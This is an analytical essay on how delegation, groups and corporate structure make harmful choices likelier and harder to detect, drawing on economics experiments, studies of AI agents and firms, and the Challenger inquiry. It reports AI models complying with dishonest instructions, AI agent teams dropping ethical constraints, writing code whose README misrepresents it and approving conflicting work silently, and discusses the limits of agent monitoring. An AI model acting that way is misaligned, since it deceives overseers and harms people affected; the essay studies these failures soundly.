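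Of the 252 participants, 124 decided alone. Each could take €10 and have one mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person did, all eight mice were killed. Falk and colleagues found that 46.0% of those deciding alone chose the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 25. At least one person in every group chose the money, so all the groups' mice were killed.

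The explanation depends on what people expect others to do. Suppose that being responsible for the deaths would feel as bad to someone as losing €40. Deciding alone, she refuses the €10. In a group, her refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If she thinks the chance of that is below one in four, her expected loss from taking the money is less than €10, so she takes it. Half the participants in groups put the chance at 10% or less. At 10%, only someone who would feel worse about the deaths than about losing €100 would refuse on this reasoning. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of people refuse regardless of what they expect others to do.

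People who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were much more likely to take the money. But Falk and colleagues asked for these estimates just after the decision, so some participants may have been excusing what they had already done. This is less of a concern because observers with nothing at stake made similar estimates in a second experiment.

The decision rule explains nearly all of the mouse deaths in the groups, leaving little to attribute to diffused responsibility. If each member had refused with a probability of 54%, as people deciding alone did, all eight would have refused in only 0.7% of groups (0.54^8). If the rule had instead killed the mice only when all eight chose the money, the same behaviour would have killed them in about 0.2% of groups. Involving more people in a release therefore makes harm more likely if any one of them can cause it, and less likely if any one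 of them can stop it. For example, a safety filter that any cloud partner can switch off is more likely to be switched off as the number of partners grows.

The second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, and the main result held. People who repeated the choice became more selfish in groups, but not when they decided alone. In another version, participants chose one after another, and almost nobody chose to donate after learning that someone had already made the selfish choice. Sign-offs in a company often happen in sequence too, and a late reviewer who believes the release is already certain may see little point in objecting.

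### When the observer can't see everything

None of these experiments measures whether delegation makes a harmful choice harder to detect. The receivers in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment and the punishers in Coffman's knew every move, and Falk and colleagues had no punishers. The experiments do suggest that detection may not be enough, because players who delegated escaped most of the punishment even though the people punishing them knew exactly what they had done. Complete records of who approved what would not necessarily remove that advantage.

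Investigators who blame the last person to act may also uncover less, because they have less reason to keep asking questions. In the Tarnbrook case, someone who found out that Ostrey had left the filter off might well stop there and never ask who had agreed to such a loose contract. This is a guess, since these games do not test how investigators behave.

Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by the economists James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim that bears more directly on detection. Chance sometimes imposed a bad division on the recipient, who could not tell whether chance or the dictator was responsible. Dictators tended to use this uncertainty to hide their own selfish choices. Deliberate shortcuts might be similarly easy to hide in a company where machines often fail for innocent reasons, since a reviewer would find it hard to distinguish a shortcut from an ordinary fault.

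A company also differs from a laboratory in ways that could strengthen or weaken these effects. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the players were anonymous students, and the unfair division gained A 12 francs, about $10, before any penalty. B shared the gain equally and never had to face A again. An engineer who carries out a risky instruction may gain nothing except keeping her job, which gives her a stronger reason to obey and perhaps a better excuse. But she can also object, resign or save the email containing the instruction. In the game, A had no way to tell B what to choose, whereas a manager who puts an instruction in writing leaves evidence that an investigator can find. Lawyers can demand that email or fight to withhold it, and a court can hold an executive to a legal duty regardless of whom an onlooker would blame.

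Companies also have good reasons to delegate, which Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately removed from their game. Almost every decision at an AI developer passes through several people because no one person could do all the work, so delegation alone is weak evidence of motive.

Some businesses seem to believe that blame-shifting works outside the laboratory. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that advertised interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". *Lucas Coffman*, a profile of the economist by the research centre IGC, suggests that people think less badly of a firm that brings in an outsider to fire staff. Neither source measures what happens in real companies.

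The direction of the blame effect is more likely to carry over than its size, which ranged from zero to 69% depending on the game. The evidence that delegation makes behaviour worse is less consistent. A small change to Bartling and Fischbacher's game would test detection directly. Receivers would see only the final division, or only a summary written by A, and researchers would count how often they penalise the person who made the choice.

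## Experiments with AI agents as delegates and as staff

In the delegation games, the delegate was a human, who might object to a harmful choice or tell somebody about it later. AI developers now give much of their work to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents can also refuse or object, but experiments suggest that they refuse dishonest instructions less often than people do, and that a group of agents can overlook a rule that an agent working alone would have followed.

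### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main game, participants saw a die roll and reported the number. Higher numbers paid more, so participants could earn more by reporting a higher number than they saw. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine report it and gave the machine instructions in one of three ways. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, gives these rates of honesty.

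| Who reports the number | What the participant does | Share who stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | Writes down which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks training data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
| A machine that pursues a goal | Picks a point on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

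People cheated more when they could give less explicit instructions. Someone giving the AI rules has to write something like "when the die shows two, report six", which is close to a confession. Someone setting a goal only picks a point nearer to profit on a scale. An investigator reading these instructions later would learn a lot from the rule and very little from the goal, although far more people cheated by setting a goal. At an AI developer, "get this model through its tests by Friday" would be a similar instruction, since it would read the same whether or not the intent was innocent.

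An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the effects held whether participants chose to delegate or had to. This suggests that delegation changes people's behaviour, and that the effects don't arise only because dishonest people prefer to use machines.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. Köbis and colleagues found that participants didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the machines were much more likely to comply. When the instructions called for outright cheating in the die game, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, complied 93% of the time. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. People complied less often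 even though they could earn a bonus for doing what the writer intended.

A dishonest instruction might need three delegates in a row to comply. If each decided independently, at the rates seen in the die game, three people would all comply about 7% of the time (0.42³) and three machines about 80% of the time (0.93³). If the machines were copies of one model that always reacted alike, all three would comply 93% of the time. Each refusal could also alert someone to the instruction, although the people who refused in these studies had nobody to report to.

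The most effective safeguard was a line in the user's instructions that explicitly forbade cheating in that task. General appeals to behave ethically did less, and even the specific ban usually left some cheating. An overseer would find this safeguard hard to rely on, because the person whose conduct is in question would have to write the ban. All the models in these studies are several generations old, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

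### One agent against an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with an AI organisation, a group of agents that have different roles, exchange messages and work towards one goal. In each comparison, the single agent and the organisation ran on the same model, so the difference lay in how the work was organised. Most of the authors work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

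Ten of the 12 tasks take place in an AI consultancy, which receives a client's request and writes a business proposal. Each request invites a kind of conduct that a US federal agency has acted against. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months, and mentions that its most profitable customers often include low-income households and some minority communities. Countrywide Financial, a real lender, paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. The organisation consists of managers, specialists and interns who email each other, and one of them writes the final proposal. The single agent gets a list of the roles and is told to imagine the discussion.

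The other two tasks are software projects. A project manager agent splits the job into tickets, and coding agents write the parts and approve each other's work. In one project, the software picks 50 news articles to recommend from a collection in which false articles tend to attract more views, and the goal is to get as many views as possible. In the other, the software decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

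Each result receives a business score and an ethics score, both between 0 and 1. In the software projects, the business score depends on views or costs, and the ethics score depends on the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases. For proposals, a panel of seven AI models bases the business score on criteria from consulting competitions and the ethics score on criteria from Claude's constitution, a published document that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The ethics score is therefore closer to measuring whether Claude follows its developer's rules than whether Claude is good.

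The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, for two successive Claude models.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations got better business results but lower ethics scores than single agents in all three settings. Some of the ethics gap in the consultancy setting arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, leaving about 78% of it.

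The AI graders might also have been rewarding cautious language. To check, the researchers paid people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so careful phrasing did not count. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so the gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how much raters would have agreed with each other, and the raters were members of the public rather than ethicists.

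### How a constraint gets lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why organisations did worse. When the managing agent split a job into narrow tasks, any constraint it left out of a task description tended to disappear. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents assigned jobs such as financial projections or web searches did them without raising any. Ford's engineers were in a similar position when they designed the Pinto to a cost target.

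One run of the news project would have been especially hard on an overseer. The brief asked for less than 5% misinformation among the 50 articles. One agent wrote the README, the file that explains what a program does, and listed minimising misinformation as a goal, though with a looser limit of 20%. Another agent wrote the code that ranks the articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

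The program lists the highest-priority articles first, so the more an article looks like misinformation, the higher it ranks. Of the articles it recommended, 88% were false. A single agent with the same brief wrote code that penalised suspected misinformation, and 20% of the articles that code recommended were false, which also missed the target but by much less.

A reviewer who read only the README would probably have approved the organisation's program. This is a small example of decoupling, and it occurred without a manager trying to impress anyone. It may have been a mistake, since a tool for fact-checkers should put the most suspicious articles first.

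Agents also ignored objections or failed to raise them. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails about ethical problems, then left the senders out of later emails. In the software team, reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In another run of the news project, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, then asked the agent responsible for ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

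Sometimes an agent's objection led to changes that would make an overseer's job harder. One organisation's proposal for the bank targeted areas where households earn less than $45,000. Its agents had raised ethical concerns, which became a "Compliance Documentation Framework" meant partly for "regulatory defense". This would have given a regulator more documents to review. An agent working alone refused the same request and suggested fairer ways to make money.

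These explanations are plausible, but they are based on reading transcripts, and the study didn't switch off any of the mechanisms to see whether the gap closed. The paper's introduction mentions experiments in which simple forms of review failed to close the gap, but the paper reports no results from them, and its conclusion leaves remedies to future work.

### Newer models and other structures

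The gap between single agents and organisations depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consultancy and the sepsis project. In the news project it stayed the same size, although single agents and organisations both scored 0.213 higher on ethics than with Opus 4.1. An organisation of Opus 4.5 agents therefore scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. But anyone who tested one Opus 4.5 agent and expected a team to behave as well would have been as far off as with Opus 4.1. Although the average gap in the consultancy was small, organisations of Opus 4.5 agents still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores, for requests about a car plant and an election.

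Sonnet 4, another Claude model, had similar gaps to Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without colleagues, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send properly formatted emails. When Shen and colleagues graded GPT proposals against OpenAI's published rules instead of Anthropic's, they found differences in only some tasks, including the bank's. They claim only that realistic cases of the problem exist, and the evidence supports that.

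Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 AI agents, some hierarchical and some flat, with different roles and different rules about who could email whom. These differences had little effect on business or ethics scores, though hierarchies scored slightly lower on both. Organisations did score lower on ethics when more of their agents were instructed to ignore it.

In the software projects with Opus 4.1, a single agent scored about 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85, so most of the drop came between one agent and two. With Opus 4.5, ethics scores kept falling as teams grew. It is very uncertain whether human companies work the same way, but if they do, changing the organisation chart would help less than making sure someone sees the whole problem.

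All these scores measure how often agents produce bad results. The researchers could read every message, so the scores don't measure how hard those results are to detect.

### Fewer people who see the work

A person who carries out a decision also knows about it and may mention it to colleagues. The engineers who closed Tarnbrook's ticket might have mentioned the odd traffic over lunch to someone on the safety team, who would have known what it meant. An agent would have closed the ticket without telling anyone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post about tracking how much AI research is automated, warns that automation could cause developers to lose important oversight of the research process.

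According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", which means it does large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works entirely without people.

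Anthropic produced these figures about its own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into 542 groups. Claude then researched how the work was done, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. There is some reason for caution about the company's evidence on this subject, because in May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and criticised its staff surveys, partly for their small samples. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other evidence persuaded it to agree.

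The 26% figure was still current in mid-October, when EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) repeated it. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports on a newer outside study, in which METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant rather than a replacement, so people still see much of the work.

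Anthropic has grown, but it has fewer people for each piece of work. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that the company tripled in size in a year, while the share of junior employees in its technical departments fell from 21% to 14%. If those departments also tripled, the number of juniors doubled. Engineers each submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, and one described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

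Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that by August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every human hour. They spend around 80% of their sessions waiting for human input. So the agents keep consulting people, but someone with a queue of waiting agents may approve requests without reading much.

### Logs in place of witnesses

Automation can also give overseers a more complete record than they usually had before. A developer can log every instruction an agent receives and every command it runs, whereas a manager's remark to an engineer in a corridor leaves no record. Shen and colleagues could trace how an objection disappeared because they had all the emails, which people investigating a human company rarely have.

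It is difficult for people to review everything that agents do. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. Of the more than one billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

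Much then depends on how well the software picks the 50. Suppose 20 of the flagged transcripts each week show something serious. People would see all 20 if the selection were perfect, but only about one every two years if it were no better than chance. Anthropic's selection is presumably far better than that, but no one can tell from counts of blocked and flagged actions how many dangerous ones got through.

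Monitors also have to compare what different agents do. In the news project, the README looked sensible on its own, and a monitor would have had to compare it with the code to find the contradiction. According to Mint, Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which is the right aim. A developer could also send every ethical objection by an agent to a person outside the project, so that other agents couldn't ignore the objection by no longer emailing the agent that raised it. That person would need help to handle objections from 30,000 agents.

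A log is still a poor substitute for a witness when the overseer is outside the company. A worried employee can go to the board or a regulator unprompted, though this can be risky, while a log helps only someone who has access to it and thinks to look, and the developer controls access. Tarnbrook's ticket, for example, was a log entry. Logging therefore probably helps a company's own safety team much more than it helps a state official.

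Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what employees have. METR's autumn study suggests how such access might be limited. Diario Popular reports that METR could interview staff and see results from unreleased models, but that Anthropic could censor non-public information in the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than usual.

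## Statistical studies of subsidiaries, distance and complexity

Studies of real companies mostly rely on official records, which cover only misconduct that somebody caught. A company with forty subsidiaries and two recorded violations may therefore be well run or just hard to inspect.

The records also depend on inspectors. Johnson points out in *Regulation by Shaming* that researchers can see whether a workplace complies with US safety rules only if an inspector visits it. A rise in recorded violations can therefore come from more visits rather than worse conduct. Inspectors' moods may matter too. *Human Bias in the Oversight of Firms* (Heese, Pérez Cavazos and Pérez Silva, 2024) found that inspectors recorded fewer violations and set lower penalties in sunny weather. Accidents were slightly more common after those inspections, which suggests that the inspectors had left real hazards unrecorded.

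### Estimating what nobody caught

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. Investors who profit from falling share prices also searched these companies for similar fraud, as did journalists. The clients hadn't expected this scrutiny, so they couldn't have improved their conduct in advance.

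Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. As with an AI developer's known incidents, the share of companies caught is the share committing fraud times the share of frauds detected. Dyck and colleagues assume that fraud was equally common in both groups and that extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. The normal detection rate is then the share of other companies caught divided by the share of former clients caught, because the unknown fraud rate cancels out.

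Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, illustrate this. The published totals imply about 51 restatements among the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and about 117 among the other companies (4.9%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.34, so only about a third of this misreporting came to light under normal scrutiny.

The table applies the method to four kinds of misconduct. The last column uses a detection rate of 33.2%, which Dyck and colleagues obtained by pooling restatements with the frauds that auditors exposed. They trust this rate most because new auditors are good at finding accounting problems but unlikely to find, say, price-fixing.

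| Kind of misconduct | Companies committing it in an average year and later caught | Estimated detection rate | Implied share of companies, using that rate | Implied share, using 33.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 0.81% | 29.4% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Accounting cases that the US markets regulator pursued | 2.64% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Securities fraud (misleading investors), from lawsuits | 3.39% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 10.2% |
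| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 13.46% | 33.7% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The main estimate is that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (3.39 ÷ 0.332 = 10.2). This figure depends heavily on the detection rate used, and the lawsuits' own rate gives only 7.2%. The frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before any court could rule on intent.

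Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. If the scrutiny after Enron exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would fall to about 27% (0.332 × 0.8) and the share of companies committing securities fraud would rise to 12.8%.

The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups seems reasonable. Andersen's clients had not looked significantly more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight earlier measures, and from 2004 to 2006 the two groups' catch rates no longer differed significantly. But some counts are small, with auditors exposing only 21 frauds in total. The estimates have also changed since a 2014 draft, in which Dyck and colleagues put the detection rate at one quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

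These figures are averages and don't show whether complicated companies hide more than simple ones. There is some evidence that fraud is no easier to find in small companies. The estimated detection rate for securities fraud was 29% among smaller public companies and 47% among large ones, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company.

The Andersen episode could still help answer the question about structure. In *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2015) tested whether some American cities really had more misconduct or whether more of it was detected there. They compared cities using only former Andersen clients, whose chances of detection were probably similar, and found much the same ranking as before. A researcher could likewise compare former Andersen clients that had many subsidiaries with those that had few. If more of the complicated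 companies had committed fraud, a difference in detection would be an unlikely explanation.

### A court ruling on parents and subsidiaries

A parent company normally has limited liability for its subsidiaries. If a subsidiary can't pay for damage it has caused, the parent loses its investment but doesn't have to pay the rest. This gives the parent less reason to spend money preventing damage that the subsidiary couldn't afford to repair.

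The US law on toxic sites, often called Superfund, partly overrides this protection by making the owners and operators of a site pay to clean it up, even after it has closed. For years federal courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. In some regions a parent counted if it could control the subsidiary, or if it did so in practice. Elsewhere a court could hold the parent liable only by "piercing the corporate veil", or setting aside the legal separation between the companies because of fraud or a similar abuse.

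The Supreme Court settled in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent is liable if a court pierces the veil or if the parent's own agents operate the facility on its behalf. Ordinary supervision, such as appointing directors, approving budgets and setting general policies, does not make it liable. So a parent can decide how much money a plant gets and what it must produce without becoming responsible for the cleanup. But if it sends its own staff to take charge of a dangerous plant, it may take on liability that a more distant parent would avoid.

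Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling to study how parent companies behave when they have more protection from liability. The ruling changed the law only in regions where courts had been strict with parents, so they compared plants there with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants with the same parent and controlled for changes that affected every plant using a given chemical.

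After the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15–17%. Output and employment didn't change measurably, so higher production doesn't explain the increase in waste. In a 2018 draft, Akey and Appel found no sign that companies had moved pollution from one plant to another. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling shouldn't have affected, showed no increase.

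The 5–9% figure is an increase in the average of log(1 + pounds), not in the pounds of waste that plants released. Akey and Appel calculated it by dividing an estimated increase of 0.047 to 0.086 by an average of 0.90. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. On this scale, going from zero to 1,000 pounds counts roughly 700 times as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. If one record in a hundred went from zero to 1,000 pounds and nothing else changed, the average would rise by 0.069, which is within the estimated range. Plants that already polluted the ground also increased their emissions, so new polluters don't explain the whole effect.

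Another weakness is that the plants report their own emissions. The law punishes false reports but not high emissions, and an official audit found that plants' figures were within 3% of the auditors' in most industries. Still, some plants may have reported more openly once their parent companies were less exposed to cleanup costs. The drop in pollution control makes a real increase in emissions more likely, although plants also report their own pollution control.

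This is fairly good evidence that protecting parent companies leads to more dangerous conduct. It isn't evidence of weaker detection, since the study uses only emissions that the plants disclosed. Much of this pollution may also have been legal, so Akey and Appel measured harm rather than misconduct. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as one would expect if parents were responding to the protection. But the ruling applied to subsidiaries that already existed, so the study doesn't show that anyone created them to avoid cleanup costs.

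Lee and Bansal's 2024 study of large chemical companies found that each extra layer in the corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in the degree of toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is a weaker basis for a causal claim than a court ruling, because the pollution may have come first. A company with dirtier plants has more reason to put layers between itself and them.

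### Shorter flights to distant sites

A company can also weaken its oversight by spreading out geographically. In *When the Boss Comes to Town*, Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2020) studied whether visits from headquarters reduce misconduct at distant sites. They couldn't observe the visits directly, so they used new airline routes, which make visits cheaper and have little to do with how any one site behaves.

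*Corporate misconduct and manager visits*, an SF Magazine column by the two researchers, describes the comparison using a new direct flight that cut two hours from the trip between Philadelphia and Portland, Oregon, in 2006. For a company with headquarters in Philadelphia and a facility in Portland, the researchers compared violations at that facility before and after the change. They then compared these with violations at the company's other facilities and at Portland facilities whose headquarters were elsewhere. Their full sample covered 423,599 facilities from 2000 to 2017, of which only 10,556 had any recorded violation. The records came from more than 44 federal agencies and mostly concerned workplace safety.

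Shorter journeys reduced the number of violations by 2% and total penalties by 23.4%, so the average penalty fell by roughly 22%. Heese and Pérez Cavazos conclude that managers concentrate on preventing the most costly violations. Penalties could also have fallen because managers who visit more often become better at negotiating them down, which would not make anyone safer.

We can't tell from the records whether the facilities behaved better or only looked better to inspectors. Better behaviour seems more likely to me here than it would in a simple comparison of near and distant sites, because a new flight gives local inspectors no obvious reason to be more lenient.

 

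But the flights may have changed more than the number of visits. Giroud found in an earlier study that new airline routes raised investment in the connected plants by 8–9% and productivity by 1.3–1.4%. A plant with newer equipment might have fewer serious accidents even if no manager ever inspected it.

The effect was concentrated in companies with weak internal controls, so good controls may partly substitute for visits. Broadband internet reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In companies that put strong pressure on staff to perform, visits led to more misconduct. A manager who visits to ask why production is behind schedule may encourage people to cut corners, and such a site could be safer without visits from headquarters.

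Regulators have distant offices too. The US workplace safety agency coordinates its inspections state by state. *Real Effects of Information Frictions Within Regulators*, a conference paper on the agency, found that companies caught in one state went on to commit fewer violations there but more in other states. The paper attributes this to offices not sharing information well. Companies may therefore benefit from divisions within a regulator, even without changing their own structure.

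### More lines of business at banks

Between 1996 and 1999, US regulators loosened the limits on what banks could do outside ordinary banking. *Business complexity and risk management* (Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, 2021) uses this change to test whether complexity makes banks harder to manage. It looks at operational risk, the risk of losses from failures such as internal fraud and improper market practices. It compares banks that the old limits had held back with other banks, and with financial companies that had never faced the limits.

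In a 2016 draft, Chernobai and colleagues reported that banks' operational losses became more frequent and larger as their business became more complex. The trend was especially strong at banks that the old rules had constrained and that already had a "Section 20" subsidiary, which could do a limited amount of securities business under those rules.

Chernobai and colleagues studied operational losses partly because of the detection problem. As they explain in their working paper, a bank's accounts show a risk only when it turns into a loss, which may be years after someone took it. Bond prices don't reflect all the risks that managers take, because investors don't know about all of them.

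But an operational loss enters the data only if someone discovers it. The true increase was larger than the recorded one if complexity makes losses harder to find, and smaller if regulators and journalists watched the newly diversified banks more closely. The study is reasonable evidence of more failures, but it can't show how complexity affected detection. It also measures complexity by the kinds of business a bank does. A bank could add a new kind of business without creating a legal entity, or create fifty entities that all do the same thing.

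Complexity also had benefits. The 2016 working paper by Chernobai and colleagues cites earlier studies in which diversification after deregulation improved banks' earnings and share performance. In *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk*, Correa and Goldberg explain why complexity could either raise or lower a bank's overall risk. Managers of a complex bank have more room to pursue their own interests, but the bank can also spread its risks and move cash to where it is needed. Which effect is larger may depend on how well the bank is governed.

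### Secrecy in tax havens

The remaining study, Morten Bennedsen and Stefan Zeume's *Corporate Tax Havens and Transparency*, examined agreements under which tax havens promise to give information to other governments. Governments signed these agreements at different times, so Bennedsen and Zeume could compare companies whose haven subsidiaries had just become less secret with companies whose subsidiaries had not. According to Akey and Appel, the sample had 17,731 listed companies in 52 countries, with more than 200,000 subsidiaries in total.

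The affected companies became more valuable on average, which suggests that secrecy had also helped some managers take money from shareholders. If havens only saved tax, shareholders should have lost money when secrecy ended. Some companies responded by moving subsidiaries to havens that had not signed an agreement.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and the study did not count actual cases of misconduct. The price rise could mean that investors expected less wrongdoing, better detection or both. The moves to other havens are better evidence about intent, since a company that pays to relocate a subsidiary after losing secrecy probably valued the secrecy, though it may have wanted that secrecy for lawful tax planning.

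### A dozen developers instead of thousands of plants

Nobody could currently repeat these studies on frontier AI developers, mainly because there are too few developers. Suppose there are ten, and five suddenly come under the kind of scrutiny that Andersen's clients faced. Investigators find a serious breach at four of those five and at one of the other five. Dyck and colleagues' method would put the normal detection rate at 25%. But even if the scrutiny made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten.

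There is also no public record of safety breaches to use in the calculation. US plants above a certain size must report every year how many pounds they release of nearly 600 chemicals. Bank supervisors collect data on operational losses, which *Operational Risk Is More Systemic than You Think* (Curti, Mihov and Sedunov, 2021) used to study how losses at large banks threaten the wider financial system. AI developers have no common unit for safety breaches. If one developer logged every blocked attempt by a model to reach the internet as an incident, and another logged only the attempts that succeeded, the more careful developer would appear to have the worse record.

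The finding about liability probably transfers best to AI, because the incentive isn't specific to chemicals. If Tarnbrook Compute, the invented data-centre subsidiary, could cause far more damage than it could pay for, its parent would have less reason to fund its safety work. This incentive arises only if the dangerous activity takes place in a subsidiary with few assets. A developer that trains and sells its models through its main company doesn't shield that company's assets in this way. The court in *Bestfoods* was interpreting a law on toxic sites, so another court wouldn't automatically apply the same test to damage caused by an AI system.

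The finding about distance is harder to apply to AI development. A safety team with a login can read a log from another continent in seconds, so flight times should matter less than access. The warning about performance pressure seems more relevant. If senior managers watch a team closely mainly because its release is late, their attention could make the work less safe.

Because there are few developers to compare, researchers could compare units inside one company, as Heese and Pérez Cavazos compared facilities. A large developer could give safety reviewers access to its many teams' logs, a few teams at a time. Recorded incidents would probably rise wherever reviewers gained access, even if conduct there improved, so the developer would need to measure detection separately.

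One way to estimate reviewers' detection rate would be to plant harmless test violations in the logs. If reviewers found 5 of 20 planted violations, their detection rate would be 25%, and 8 real violations on record would suggest about 32 in total (8 ÷ 0.25). That estimate would be too low if the real violations were harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely when the person planting them doesn't know what the reviewers are missing.

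## Official inquiries into disasters and frauds

Investigators in official inquiries read memos and question the people who wrote them, so they can often show how a particular warning failed to reach a particular reviewer. Company statistics rarely show this. Four well-documented cases are the space shuttle Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the energy company Enron and Volkswagen's diesel cars. For each, it helps to ask who made the decision, who carried it out, what the reviewers saw, where the information stopped and how it eventually became known.

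### The night before Challenger's launch

NASA approved shuttle launches through four levels of review. Contractors at Level IV certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers checked this at Level III and reported to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Level II. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, chaired the final review at Level I. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the booster rockets, and Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project from NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and since 1982 NASA had classed them as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

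The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening of 27 January 1986 from testimony. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had found soot and blackened grease behind the seals after that flight. In a teleconference, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

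Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers kept objecting. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. Lund later testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that on that night he and his colleagues had tried and failed to prove that the motor wouldn't work.

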